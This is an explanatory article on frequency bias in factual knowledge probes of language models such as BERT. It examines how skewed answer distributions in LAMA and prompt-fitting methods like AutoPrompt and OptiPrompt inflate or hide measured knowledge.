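# Frequency bias in knowledge probes: how common but wrong answers can hide what a language model knows

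## What does a knowledge probe measure, and how can a common answer hide a known one?

A knowledge probe tests which facts a language model holds. The tester gives the model short questions or factual statements with a piece missing, and counts how often it answers correctly. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to assign a probability to every possible missing or upcoming word. This training does not separate facts from habits of speech, so a probe score reflects both. Frequency bias is a tendency to rank common answers above rarer ones beyond what the evidence about the subject supports. Because of it, a model can answer incorrectly even when it has learned the fact, or answer correctly only because the right answer is a common one.

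Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *SPE*, probed BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, for the composer Richard Wagner's field of work. With one method of asking, its top answers were "music", "history", "psychology" and then "opera". The dataset's answer is "opera", so the test recorded an error. "Music" is a reasonable answer for Wagner, but "history" and "psychology" also ranked above "opera", and there is little reason to choose them except that they are common names for a field of work. With another method of asking, "opera" came first.

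### The probe and its score

A fact in a probe has a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Richard Wagner, field of work, opera). The prompt includes the subject and leaves the object blank. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced the LAMA ("language model analysis") probe in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, and most later work either uses it or disputes it. Its most used part, T-REx, has 34,039 facts from the public database Wikidata, covering 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each. They wrote one template by hand for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]".

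The test puts the subject's name into the template and a marker for a missing word in the object's place. The model then gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes tokens, the units in which a model handles text, as roughly words, with some words split into several pieces. LAMA includes only single-token objects, because longer answers would require extra scoring choices that obscure the measurement. It ranks the tokens that all the tested models' vocabularies share, about 21,000 in total. If the data lists several correct objects for a subject, LAMA keeps the one being tested and removes the others from the ranking. The model scores 1 for the fact if the correct object ranks first and 0 otherwise.

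The share of facts with a score of 1 is called P@1, or precision at one. Petroni and colleagues computed it for each relation and averaged the results, so a relation with a few dozen facts counts as much as one with a thousand. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 31.1% overall. It scored 68.0% on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" and 24.7% on many-to-many relations such as "shares border with".

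P@1 counts only the model's top-ranked answer. When asked for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, the larger version of BERT gave Rome and Florence the same log probability to one decimal place. Rome ranked first but Florence was correct, so the model scored zero, as it would have if Florence had ranked thousandth.

### Why the score was supposed to be a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues noticed that a different template would have done better for some relations, and concluded that the score is a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared the model to a database that stores a relation under the name "works-for". A user who asks for "is-working-for" gets no answers, although the facts are there. A poor prompt can likewise miss some of what the model knows, and a better one can only reveal more.

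This argument covers the wrong answers, but it also assumes that a model which fills the blank correctly does so because it knows the fact. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, asked whether the lower-bound reading holds, since a guesser that has learned only which answers are usual for a relation also gets some facts right. Petroni and colleagues had themselves warned that BERT's good results might come from words that often occur together. If some correct answers come without knowledge, a score of 31.1% doesn't guarantee that the model knows at least 31.1% of the facts, so the score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what it knows.

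### Which answers compete

The score also depends on the list of candidates. The probe picks the candidate w with the highest p(w | prompt), the probability of w in the blank. In open-vocabulary querying, as in the original LAMA, the candidates are all the tokens in the shared vocabulary. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) proposed typed querying in *Multilingual LAMA*. This method restricts the candidates to a set C of answers of the right kind, which they filled with all the objects that occur in the relation.

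Their reason was that open querying tests several skills at once. Before it can use what it knows about capitals, the model must work out that "X is the capital of" calls for a country and find a form of the word that fits the grammar. In one LAMA example, "English bulldog is a subclass of", the larger BERT ranked "dogs" first, "breeds" second and the correct "dog" third. The top answer has the wrong grammatical number, which doesn't show that the model is ignorant about bulldogs.

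Typed querying raises scores, which is one reason papers report different LAMA results for the same model and hand-written prompts. For BERT-base, *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports 37.1%, and *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (Dufter, Kassner and Schütze, 2021) reports 39.6%.

| Source | Facts | Competing answers | P@1, BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
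| Petroni and colleagues | T-REx | About 21,000 shared tokens | 31.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | T-REx | Single-token answers of the right type | 37.1% |
| Kassner and colleagues | T-REx and Google-RE, a smaller set | All objects of the relation | 38.5% |
| Dufter and colleagues | T-REx | All objects of the relation | 39.6% |

The lower three rows also differ from one another in their facts or exact candidates. Two papers can therefore report scores six points apart with no difference in what the model has learned.

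BERT fills gaps in the middle of a sentence, while most current models predict the next word. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) presents a typed probe that works with both. Each fact is written out as one full sentence per candidate answer, and the model's likelihood for each sentence is its score. In the paper's illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" gets a log-likelihood of −6.2 and the same sentence with Bandar Seri Begawan gets −7.1, so the probe takes Kampala as the model's answer. Answers can be any length. Typing does not remove frequency bias, because the common wrong answer is usually of the right type too.

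### Four things called frequency

Papers in this field use the word "frequency" for at least four quantities, and they can come apart.

*Word frequency* is how often a word occurs in general text. Li and colleagues report it as a base-10 logarithm, so a difference of one means a tenfold difference in use. *Answer frequency* is how often an object is the correct answer within one relation of a dataset. "Antarctica" is a much rarer word than "Europe", but Wiland and colleagues found that it is the correct answer for 72% of the facts in LAMA's continent relation. Rebalancing the dataset changes answer frequency but not the model.

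*Fact frequency* is how often a subject and its correct object appear together in the training text. A rare word can belong to a frequent fact. For example, "Kampala" is uncommon in English overall but appears regularly in text about Uganda. Developers seldom publish their training text, so researchers often have to estimate fact frequency from the subject's popularity. Fact frequency matters for current models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* and found that the strongest ones store popular and obscure facts almost equally well, with a gap of a few percentage points, but the gap in recalling them often exceeds 25%.

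The last quantity is *prompt bias*, the uneven ranking a model gives to possible answers when the prompt names no subject. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) describes a model that ranks "French" above "English" as a person's native language even when the prompt doesn't name the person. Word frequency, answer frequency and fact frequency are counts in some body of text or data, but prompt bias depends on the particular model and wording, and a tester can only find it by running the model.

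### How a common answer wins

Suppose that, given the prompt alone, a model assigns a probability of 0.80 to a common answer A, 0.05 to a rarer answer B and 0.15 to all other answers combined. The tester then adds the name of a subject for which B is correct. The model has learned something about this subject, so the name multiplies B's weight by ten and leaves the other weights unchanged. The weights now add up to 1.45, so each must be divided by 1.45 to give a probability.

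| Answer | Prompt alone | Factor from the subject | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (common, wrong) | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B (rarer, correct) | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| All others | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A still comes first and the probe records an error, although the subject's evidence favours B over A by ten to one. The prompt favoured A by 0.80 to 0.05, or sixteen to one, so the evidence would have to favour B by more than sixteen to one for B to win. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed a score that reweighs each option by its prior likelihood in the context of the task. Here that means dividing the last column by the first column of numbers, which gives about 0.7 for A and 6.9 for B and recovers the ten-to-one ratio.

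Preferring a common answer can be reasonable. If A were the right answer for 80% of all subjects and B for 5%, A would still be the better bet after tenfold evidence for B. This is why the definition of frequency bias includes the words "beyond what the evidence supports". The preference is a bias to the extent that it comes from something other than the true shares, such as the wording of the prompt or a word that the training text happens to repeat often. But even when A is a good guess, the tester learns little from it about what the model has learned about this subject.

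The bias can raise or lower a model's score. Suppose a relation has 100 facts, with A correct for 70 and B for 30, and the prompt stays the same. A model with no evidence about any subject always answers A and scores 70%. A model whose evidence always favors the right answer tenfold also answers A every time and scores 70%. Because of the bias, the first model gets credit for 70 facts it has no evidence about, while the second loses credit for 30 facts on which its evidence favors the right answer. If A were correct for 30 facts and B for 70, both models would score 30%. If the second model's evidence were twentyfold instead of tenfold, it would score 100%.

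Both effects appear in measurements on BERT. Dufter and colleagues found that its typed answers within a relation tend to concentrate on one object, often the most frequent correct one. When they removed the facts with that object as the answer, P@1 fell from 39.6% to 35.7%. A simple word-similarity method improved slightly on the same reduced set, from 41.2% to 42.5%, so the remaining facts were not harder for both methods. Xu and colleagues showed the opposite effect when they asked BERT-base for the religion of Albanians, to which the dataset's answer is "Muslim". The model answered "Christian", which the prompt strongly favoured even before a subject was filled in. After they subtracted the prompt's contribution from the model's internal state, without retraining it, "Muslim" ranked first. They chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

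Near misses are also common in newer models. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer. This cue corrected about two-thirds of the errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but fewer than a third when the token had ranked outside the top thousand. The result fits the A and B picture but doesn't prove it, because the cue gives away part of the answer and the word ranked first may not have been a common one.

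### What "knows" means

Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as completing the sentence correctly. By that definition, the model in the example does not know that the answer is B, so A is not hiding a known answer. The definition is convenient, but it oddly credits the model that always answers A with knowing 70 facts.

There is no agreed alternative. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared LAMA-style probing with five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and found that it usually omits a condition, such as consistency with the model's other beliefs. Of the philosophers they discuss, Crispin Sartwell excludes lucky guesses because a guess is not a belief, and Robert Nozick excludes them because they lack justification. Calderon and colleagues distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at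 least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia context. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers all four differently phrased questions about it, two of which give the object and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the facts tested but fail to recall 25–33% when they must answer without intermediate reasoning.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures knowledge by degree, as the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct one scores higher. This measure gives B credit for ranking second, but it does not by itself remove the bias that comes from the prompt. If the 0.15 in the example is split among fifteen other answers with 0.01 each, B beats fifteen of its sixteen rivals by raw probability, a score of 0.94. But B already beat the same fifteen before the tester named the subject. The tenfold change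 shows what the model has learned about the subject, and neither ranking reflects it. The definition leaves the scoring method open, so one could apply it to scores that correct for the prompt.

From here on, a model knows a fact if it holds evidence specific to the subject that favours the correct object. *Masking* occurs when a common wrong answer outranks the correct one even though the model holds such evidence. This definition of knowledge is fairly generous, since a model that correctly infers an Italian birthplace from an Italian-sounding name alone would qualify. It also makes testing more laborious, because the tester must also find out how the model ranks the answers without the subject.

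## How uneven are the answers in probing datasets, and what does guessing score?

The simplest way to guess in a knowledge probe is to give the same answer to every question about a relation. Suppose a relation has 100 facts, each linking a musician to a genre. Jazz is correct for 70 of the musicians, and each of ten other genres is correct for 3. Someone who always answers "jazz" scores 70% without reading the names. The majority baseline is the score from always giving the relation's most frequent correct object.

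### How skewed LAMA is

Several LAMA relations resemble this example. For each one, the table shows how often a single common answer is correct, alongside BERT-base's score. Both figures come from Zhong and colleagues, who used LAMA's hand-written templates and let the model predict any word in the shared vocabulary.

| Relation | Common answer | Share of facts | BERT-base, P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
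| Continent | Antarctica | 72.3% | 25.4% |
| Native language | French | 60.1% | 72.2% |
| Genre | jazz | 55.4% | 0.8% |
| Religion | Islam | 53.7% | 0.6% |
| Position played | midfielder | 41.7% | 0.5% |
| Instrument | piano | 22.8% | 7.6% |

On five of these six relations, always giving the most common answer would beat BERT-base by a wide margin. Grammar explains some of the gap. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *DLAMA*, found a similarly low religion score for mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, and traced it to the template "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion". The blank needs an adjective such as "Muslim" or "Christian", but all except seven of the dataset's answers are nouns such as "Islam".

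Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) calculated in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that the majority baseline averages 22.0% over all 41 relations. The baseline is only 1.8% on the two capital-city relations, where nearly every subject has its own answer. The average over all relations drops to 2.2% under their alternative scoring, which gives every distinct answer equal weight.

This guesser has an unfair advantage because it uses the test answers to find the most common one. Zhong and colleagues instead had a simple program learn the most common answers from separate Wikidata facts, and it scored 17.3%. When the program could also use the words in the subject's name, it scored 24.6%. Its score on the "member of" relation rose from 2.2% to 59.6%, apparently because it learned that anything with "football" in its name belongs to FIFA. Prompts trained on such facts can pick up the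 same regularities.

The same P@1 can mean different things for different relations, because some have much more skewed answers than others. *Selective-LAMA* (Yoshikawa and Okazaki, 2023) compares two relations on which BERT-base does about equally well, scoring 62.1% for capitals and 65.0% for the languages a person speaks. For capitals, the model's five most frequent answers made up 8.4% of its answers and were the correct answers for 4.7% of the facts. For languages, where the most frequent answer was English, those figures were 78.4% and 68.7%. Lucky guesses could therefore explain much of the languages score but very little of the capitals score.

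### Where the skew comes from

One source of the unevenness is how LAMA samples its facts. It draws them at random from T-REx, which automatically matches Wikidata facts to the summaries of English Wikipedia articles, so an obscure entry is as likely to be picked as a famous one. Wiland and colleagues connect this to the dominance of Antarctica in the continent relation. That relation's subjects include many small islands, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, which are unlikely to appear in any text outside an encyclopedia.

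Wikidata's coverage is also uneven. Keleg and Magdy used the same query to search it for genre facts from 22 Arab countries and 21 Western ones, with a limit of 1,000 facts per group. They reached the limit for the Western countries but found only 452 facts for the Arab ones.

The single-token rule narrows the answers further. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) point out in *KAMEL* that the tokens shared by several models are all very frequent words. LAMA's places are therefore often countries or large, well-known cities, and rarely villages. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 United Nations members and found that the rule excludes 32% of them for the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters, and 88% for RoBERTa, a related model. Among genres, the rule keeps "jazz" and "opera" but excludes any two-word name, such as "heavy metal".

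Kalo and Fichtel built KAMEL, a dataset without this restriction. The models they tested reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 52.90% on LAMA but 17.62% on KAMEL. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of the token rule, because KAMEL also has 234 relations, numerical answers and questions with several correct answers.

Keleg and Magdy also measured a tilt toward the West. In 26 relations that involve people or places, they counted the facts connected to 21 Western countries. These facts make up 57.1% of the total in T-REx and 63.6% in LAMA. Keleg and Magdy suspect that the single-token rule increased the share, but judging by their detailed figures, the overall rise seems to come from LAMA's limit of 1,000 facts per relation. T-REx has 732,500 facts in the "country" relation alone, and only 44.0% of them are Western, so this relation lowers the overall share much more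 in T-REx than in LAMA. If every relation counts equally, the Western share averages about 62.7% in T-REx and 61.9% in LAMA.

Within single relations, however, the share changes a great deal in both directions. From T-REx to LAMA, the share of Western facts rises from 17.0% to 58.8% in the genre relation and falls from 45.5% to 14.8% in the religion relation. The cap of 1,000 facts can't explain the rise for genre, because X-FACTR, also sampled from T-REx with the same cap, has a Western share of 18.3%. The token rule is a plausible cause.

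If a dataset's facts come mostly from one region, a model can seem to know a relation when it is only repeating a default answer. Keleg and Magdy's dataset, DLAMA, has separate sets of facts for different regions. On the "country of origin" relation, BERT-base scored 79.7% on the Asian set and 4.3% on the Western set. The model answers "Japan" far too often, and Japan is a correct answer for most of the Asian facts.

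### BERT against a guesser and simple word vectors

Dufter and colleagues compared BERT-base with the majority baseline, which they call an "oracle", and with a method that has no information about the relation. This method uses fastText, which represents each word as a fixed list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. For each fact, the method picked the candidate object whose vector was most similar to the subject's. BERT-base chose from the same candidates but received the usual template. The template's wording can't bias the fastText method towards an answer, because that method never receives a template.

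| | Majority baseline | BERT-base | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P@1, all facts | 22.0% | 39.6% | 41.2% |
| P@1, without facts that have the commonest answer | 0% | 35.7% | 42.5% |
| P@1, LAMA-UHN (without helpful names) | 23.7% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| Distinct answers given per relation | 1 | 85 | 119 |
| Entropy of the answers | 3.68 | 6.48 | 7.33 |

BERT-base beats the majority baseline by 17.6 points, so it does much more than repeat the most common answers. But its answers are less varied than the word vectors' answers. A relation has 151 candidate answers on average, and BERT-base never used 66 of them.

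Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread over the candidates. The values in the table seem to be calculated with natural logarithms over all 41 relations together, because one answer for each of 41 equally large relations would give 3.71, close to the baseline's 3.68. If so, BERT-base's answers are about as varied as an even choice among 16 candidates per relation, and the word vectors' answers as an even choice among 37.

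The second row gives the most informative comparison. Facts whose answer is the most common one for their relation make up 22.0% of the total. If we treat the averages as a single pool, BERT-base got about 53% of these facts right and 36% of the rest, while the word vectors got about 37% of them right and 42% of the rest. These estimates are rough because the share of the most common answer varies by relation.

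The pattern could also mean that BERT-base has learned more about subjects with common answers, but some of its errors are hard to explain that way. It gave "jazz" as the genre of Giulio Caccini and Nicolas Dalayrac, two opera composers who died long before jazz existed. Dufter and colleagues note that "jazz" is its usual answer for this relation. The word vectors got both composers right. But this method picks answers only by similarity, which led it to answer, for example, that Ukraine shares a border with Ukraine, so its higher overall score doesn't make it a better store of facts.

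They also need a large vocabulary. With one million entries they scored 41.2%, but with 30,000 entries of their own they scored 16.4%, below the majority baseline. Dufter and colleagues also tested mBERT in nine languages besides English, and it scored below the baseline in six of them. In Thai, mBERT scored 13.5% and the baseline scored 23.7%.

### Why removing helpful names leaves the skew in place

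A name can also give away the answer. An Italian-sounding name suggests an Italian birthplace, and "Apple Watch" includes the name of its maker. Nina Poerner, Ulli Waltinger and Hinrich Schütze removed such items from LAMA to create LAMA-UHN ("unhelpful names"), which keeps about 27,000 of the 34,000 facts.

Their filter is based on whether the name helps, regardless of how often the answer is correct for other subjects. The skew therefore remains, and the majority baseline rises from 22.0% to 23.7%. Jiang and colleagues found that the average number of distinct answers per relation falls from 150.9 to 120.5 and the entropy of the correct answers falls slightly, from 3.6 to 3.4.

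The jazz relation shows how this can happen. Suppose that 10 of the 30 answers other than jazz can be guessed from the name, perhaps because it contains the word "opera", but none of the 70 jazz answers can. After the filter removes those 10 facts, 90 remain, and always answering "jazz" scores 78% instead of 70%.

Models lose points on LAMA-UHN. BERT-base's lead over the majority baseline shrinks from 17.6 points to 7.0 when it chooses among the relation's objects. Zhong and colleagues report that when it chooses from the whole vocabulary, it scores 21.8%, below the 23.8% they calculate for the baseline.

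### What happens when every answer is equally common

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built WIKI-UNI, a dataset without the skew. For each of LAMA's 41 relations, they drew 50,000 random Wikidata facts with a single-token answer. They dropped facts whose answers were outside the model's vocabulary, grouped the rest by answer and found the median group size. Then they deleted every group smaller than the median and randomly cut every larger group down to it, so that within a relation each remaining answer is correct equally often. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA.

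The median group size in the jazz relation is 3, so this procedure keeps 3 jazz facts and all 30 of the others. Always answering "jazz" then scores 3 out of 33, or 9%.

Cao and colleagues tested BERT-large with LAMA's templates and the whole vocabulary. Its score fell by almost half, but its answers hardly changed.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five commonest correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
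| Facts for which BERT-large gave one of its five commonest answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| P@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

They also counted how often the model gave each answer on LAMA and WIKI-UNI. For more than half of the relations, the two sets of counts had a correlation above 0.8. This held for hand-written templates and for two kinds of automatically produced prompts. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern, scoring 23.7% on LAMA and 13.6% on WIKI-UNI.

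The table lets us calculate the minimum share of BERT-large's answers that were common but wrong. Any five answers can be correct for at most 7.8% of WIKI-UNI on average, but BERT-large gave its five most frequent answers for 52.2% of the facts. At least 44.4% of its answers were therefore among those five and wrong. This minimum does not depend on how difficult the facts are.

A common answer is also a sensible guess for a model with no evidence about the subject. The concentration therefore shows which answers BERT-large falls back on, but not whether it knew the right ones or how often the fallback hides something it has learned.

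Some of the favourite answers may not even be the right type of word. BERT-large's answer had the right type for only 68% of the LAMA facts. Cao and colleagues put ten example facts from the same relation before each question, which raised the LAMA score from 30.4% to 36.2%. Most of the gain came from the model giving answers of the right type more often. Among candidates of that type, the correct answer moved up in the ranking for 33% of the facts and down for 31%, so the examples did little to help the model choose between cities, for example.

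### How much of the fall is bias?

Cao and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores mainly measured how well the prompts fit the dataset's answers. The similarity of the answers supports this conclusion, but the 13.9-point fall is weaker evidence than it seems, because it would measure lost credit for guessing only if the facts in WIKI-UNI were as easy as those in LAMA. There are reasons to doubt that they are.

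LAMA's facts match passages in Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training text. Cao and colleagues sampled Wikidata directly, without checking whether any text states the facts, so their subjects may be more obscure. Deleting the small groups removes the rarest answers, which may make the dataset easier, but trimming the large groups gives moderately rare answers as much weight as the most common ones. If the model has read less about the moderately rare answers, its score will fall even if it has no bias toward common words.

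A simple calculation separates two of these effects. Within a relation, let p(o) be the share of facts whose correct answer is o, and a(o) the model's accuracy on those facts. P@1 is the sum of p(o) × a(o) over all answers. With L for LAMA and U for WIKI-UNI, and for answers that occur in both datasets, the fall in P@1 is

Σ [p_L(o) − p_U(o)] × a_L(o) + Σ p_U(o) × [a_L(o) − a_U(o)].

The first sum is the effect of changing the mix of answers. The second is the effect of asking about different subjects that have the same answers, so it would include any effect of the subjects being more obscure.

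Suppose a model gets all 70 jazz facts right, along with 15 of the 30 others, for a score of 85%. On an even dataset that keeps only 3 of the jazz facts and all 30 others, it gets 18 of 33 right, or 55%. On an even dataset of the same size about less famous musicians, it gets 3 jazz facts and only 5 others right, or 24%. The score falls 61 points in total, and about half of that comes from the harder subjects, but the 85% and 24% alone are not enough to work that out.

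A cleaner experiment would draw two datasets from the same pool of Wikidata facts, one with LAMA's distribution of answers and one with an even distribution. For each answer, the subjects in the two datasets should be equally well known. The experimenter could judge this by the length of their Wikipedia articles. The second sum should then be close to zero. The experimenter could also test the word vectors on both datasets. If their score fell as much as BERT's on the even dataset, the facts with rarer answers would probably be harder for reasons unrelated to BERT's preferences.

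Even the first sum does not measure bias alone. A model could score high on jazz facts because it answers "jazz" by default, or because it has learned a lot about jazz musicians. Its answers for other musicians can distinguish the two. If it also answers "jazz" for most opera composers, a default is the better explanation. If it rarely does, it can probably tell jazz musicians from other musicians.

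Dufter and colleagues only removed facts from LAMA, so their test avoids the problem of new subjects. The 3.9-point drop for BERT-base, with a small rise for the word vectors, is therefore better evidence of bias than the larger drop on WIKI-UNI. The sizes of the two drops aren't comparable, because Dufter and colleagues removed just one answer per relation and left the rest of the skew in place.

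Newer datasets are designed to balance the answers without including too many obscure subjects. Wiland and colleagues criticise WIKI-UNI because seven of its 41 relations hold more than half of its facts. For BEAR, they sampled 78 relations of roughly equal size in which every answer is correct equally often, and they preferred subjects and objects with Wikipedia pages in several languages. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) lists balanced answers among BEAR's advantages over earlier probes.

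On a balanced relation with 11 candidates, always giving the same answer scores only 9%. Balancing reduces the score from guessing, but it also increases the share of facts where masking can occur. A default of "jazz" could hide a known answer for at most 30 of 100 facts in the original jazz relation, compared with up to 30 of 33 in the balanced version.

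## Do better prompts draw out more knowledge, or learn which answers are common?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 48.6% by changing only the prompts. If the score is a lower bound on knowledge, BERT-base knew at least 48.6% of the facts all along. But the researchers chose the better prompts using other Wikidata facts, and a prompt chosen this way can also encode which answers are common.

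| Prompts | Fitted to training facts? | P@1, all relations | P@1, capital-city relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (LAMA) | No | 31.1% | 68.0% |
| Mined and paraphrased (LPAQA) | Yes, by selection | 34.1% | 65.0% |
| AutoPrompt, five tokens | Yes, token by token | 42.2% | 58.0% |
| OptiPrompt | Yes, by adjusting vectors | 48.6% | 59.6% |

These figures come from Zhong and colleagues, who re-evaluated the AutoPrompt prompts. The original AutoPrompt paper reports 42.9% with five tokens and 43.3% with seven. On the two relations in the last column, which have no common answer to learn, every fitted prompt did worse than the hand-written one. Zhong and colleagues suspect that good prompts for these relations are rare and hard to find by automatic search.

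### How each kind of prompt is made

Jiang and colleagues produced the LPAQA prompts by mining and paraphrasing. To mine prompts, they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact. They kept the words between the two, such as "was born in", or parsed the sentence to find phrases such as "capital of X is Y". To paraphrase a prompt, they translated it into German in seven ways and each version back in seven ways, then ranked the results by round-trip probability. They tried up to 40 prompts per relation on about 950 training facts and kept the one with the most correct answers. Choosing among the hand-written prompts and their paraphrases gave the 34.1%. A weighted combination of mined and hand-written prompts reached 39.6%.

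*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped the requirement that prompts be readable. Its program starts with the subject, a row of placeholder tokens and the blank. It calculates how small changes to one placeholder would affect the probability of the correct answers in a batch of training facts, and uses this to estimate which tokens in the vocabulary would help most in that position. It then runs the model with the most promising tokens, keeps the best one and repeats the process. To ask for the genre of the musician Hall Overton, for example, the program gives the model "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto", followed by the blank.

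OptiPrompt, which Zhong and colleagues developed, does without tokens. BERT-base turns every token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it. OptiPrompt inserts vectors of its own and adjusts their numbers directly, while the model itself stays fixed. With five vectors, that makes 3,840 adjustable numbers per relation. The best version starts from the vectors of the hand-written template. For a set D of training pairs of a subject s and an object o, the method minimises the loss

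L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | prompt containing s).

The loss falls when the prompt helps the model tell subjects apart, but it can also fall when the prompt makes common answers more probable for every subject. In the relation with 70 jazz musicians and ten other genres with 3 musicians each, the loss is 2.40 if the model gives all eleven genres the same probability. If the prompt leads the model to give jazz 0.70 and each other genre 0.03 for every musician, the loss falls to 1.30, even though the model is using nothing it knows about individual musicians.

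All three methods use separate facts for training and testing. But both sets come from the same sources, and answers that are common in one tend to be common in the other. The methods differ in how much they can learn about which answers are common. LPAQA makes one choice from a short list, AutoPrompt chooses five or seven tokens from the whole vocabulary, and OptiPrompt sets thousands of numbers.

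### Prompts that settle on one answer

Even LPAQA's limited choice of prompts can shift the model towards a common answer. The hand-written prompt for the "position held" relation is "X has the position of", and LPAQA's version adds "a". Zhong and colleagues found that this change raised the share of facts for which BERT-base answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" is correct for 27.3% of the facts, and the score doubled from 8.0% to 16.1%.

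Jiang and colleagues also scored the prompts by giving every distinct answer equal weight, and the results support the same conclusion. On that measure, the hand-written prompts and the best single LPAQA prompts both score 22.8%, so the three-point gain disappears. The weighted combination still gains 3.8 points, compared with 8.5 under the usual scoring.

To keep AutoPrompt from writing a common answer into the prompt, Shin and colleagues barred it from using proper nouns or any word that was a correct answer in the training facts. But a prompt can suggest a word without containing it. For example, BERT-base almost always completes another AutoPrompt prompt for genre, "X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid", with "jazz". Zhong and colleagues list six relations in which AutoPrompt's prompt draws out the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Based on their scores for each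 relation, these six account for 3.5 of the 11.1 points that AutoPrompt gained over the hand-written prompts. Shin and colleagues noted that their prompts often just make the most common answer more likely, and suggested rebalancing the training facts.

Other gains are better explained by grammar. One of the mined prompts for religion, "X who converted to", takes a noun such as "Islam", which avoids the grammatical mismatch of the hand-written template. Jiang and colleagues found that this prompt raised the score by 60.0 points, more than the 53.7% that always answering "Islam" would score.

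### What an untrained network can "recall"

Zhong and colleagues tested how much a prompt can learn from its training facts by fitting prompts to a network with BERT-base's structure but random parameters, the numbers that training normally sets. This network was never trained on text, so its correct answers can only come from the facts used to fit the prompt. In a second control, they randomised only the vectors that represent words and kept the rest of the trained model. They also fine-tuned both networks, adjusting all the parameters on the training facts. The averages below are calculated from their results for each relation.

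| Method | Trained BERT-base | Random word vectors | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 20.3% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 25.8% | 21.0% |

On a smaller set of facts whose answers are single tokens in every model compared, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the trained BERT-base and 19.9% with the random one.

A network without knowledge can score this well because its parameters, although random, stay fixed. To rank answers, the network compares its internal state at the blank with one vector for each token. OptiPrompt can search for input vectors that push this state towards the vector for "French". The subject's name also moves the state, but if the prompt moves it more, "French" ranks first for everyone. French is the correct native language for 60.1% of the subjects, and OptiPrompt scored 60.1% on that relation with the random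 network. Over all relations, the most common training answer accounts for 15.9 of the 16.6 points.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use clues in names. The fully random network learned to name the manufacturer of 70.2% of products, although the most common answer in the training data is correct for only 8.9%.

The trained model may also know many of the facts that an untrained one can guess, so subtracting 16.6 from 48.6 doesn't show that BERT-base knows 32.0% of the facts. The subtraction can also overstate what the model knows, because a trained model may be easier to steer toward common answers. AutoPrompt found no prompts that worked in the random network, but for six relations it found prompts that made the trained one give nearly the same answer every time.

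The control is more useful for comparing models. With OptiPrompt, BERT-large scored 1.9 points higher than BERT-base, but its random version scored 0.6 points lower than BERT-base's. BERT-large's advantage therefore probably doesn't come from being better at exploiting the training facts, and Zhong and colleagues suggest it may store 1 or 2% more of the facts.

### Gains on easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues next divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if at least one of three programs fitted to the training facts could predict it, and hard otherwise. The three were the simple program that uses the words in the subject's name and the two fine-tuned networks, one with random word vectors and one with random parameters.

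| Prompts | Easy (10,546 facts) | Gain over hand-written | Hard (23,493 facts) | Gain over hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | – | 24.3% | – |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 5.5 | 25.6% | 1.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7 | 26.7% | 2.4 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 34.1 | 33.0% | 8.7 |

About five-sixths of AutoPrompt's gain comes from easy facts, compared with a little under two-thirds of OptiPrompt's, if we weight the easy and hard parts by their number of facts. These shares are approximate because the scores are averages over relations. OptiPrompt beats AutoPrompt by 7.4 points on the easy facts and 6.3 on the hard ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the training facts and at drawing out what the model knows.

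The split between easy and hard facts doesn't show where any single answer came from. BERT-base answered 41.5% of the easy facts correctly with hand-written prompts, which were not fitted to any data, so it probably knows some of them. Some hard facts may also be predictable from patterns that the three programs missed.

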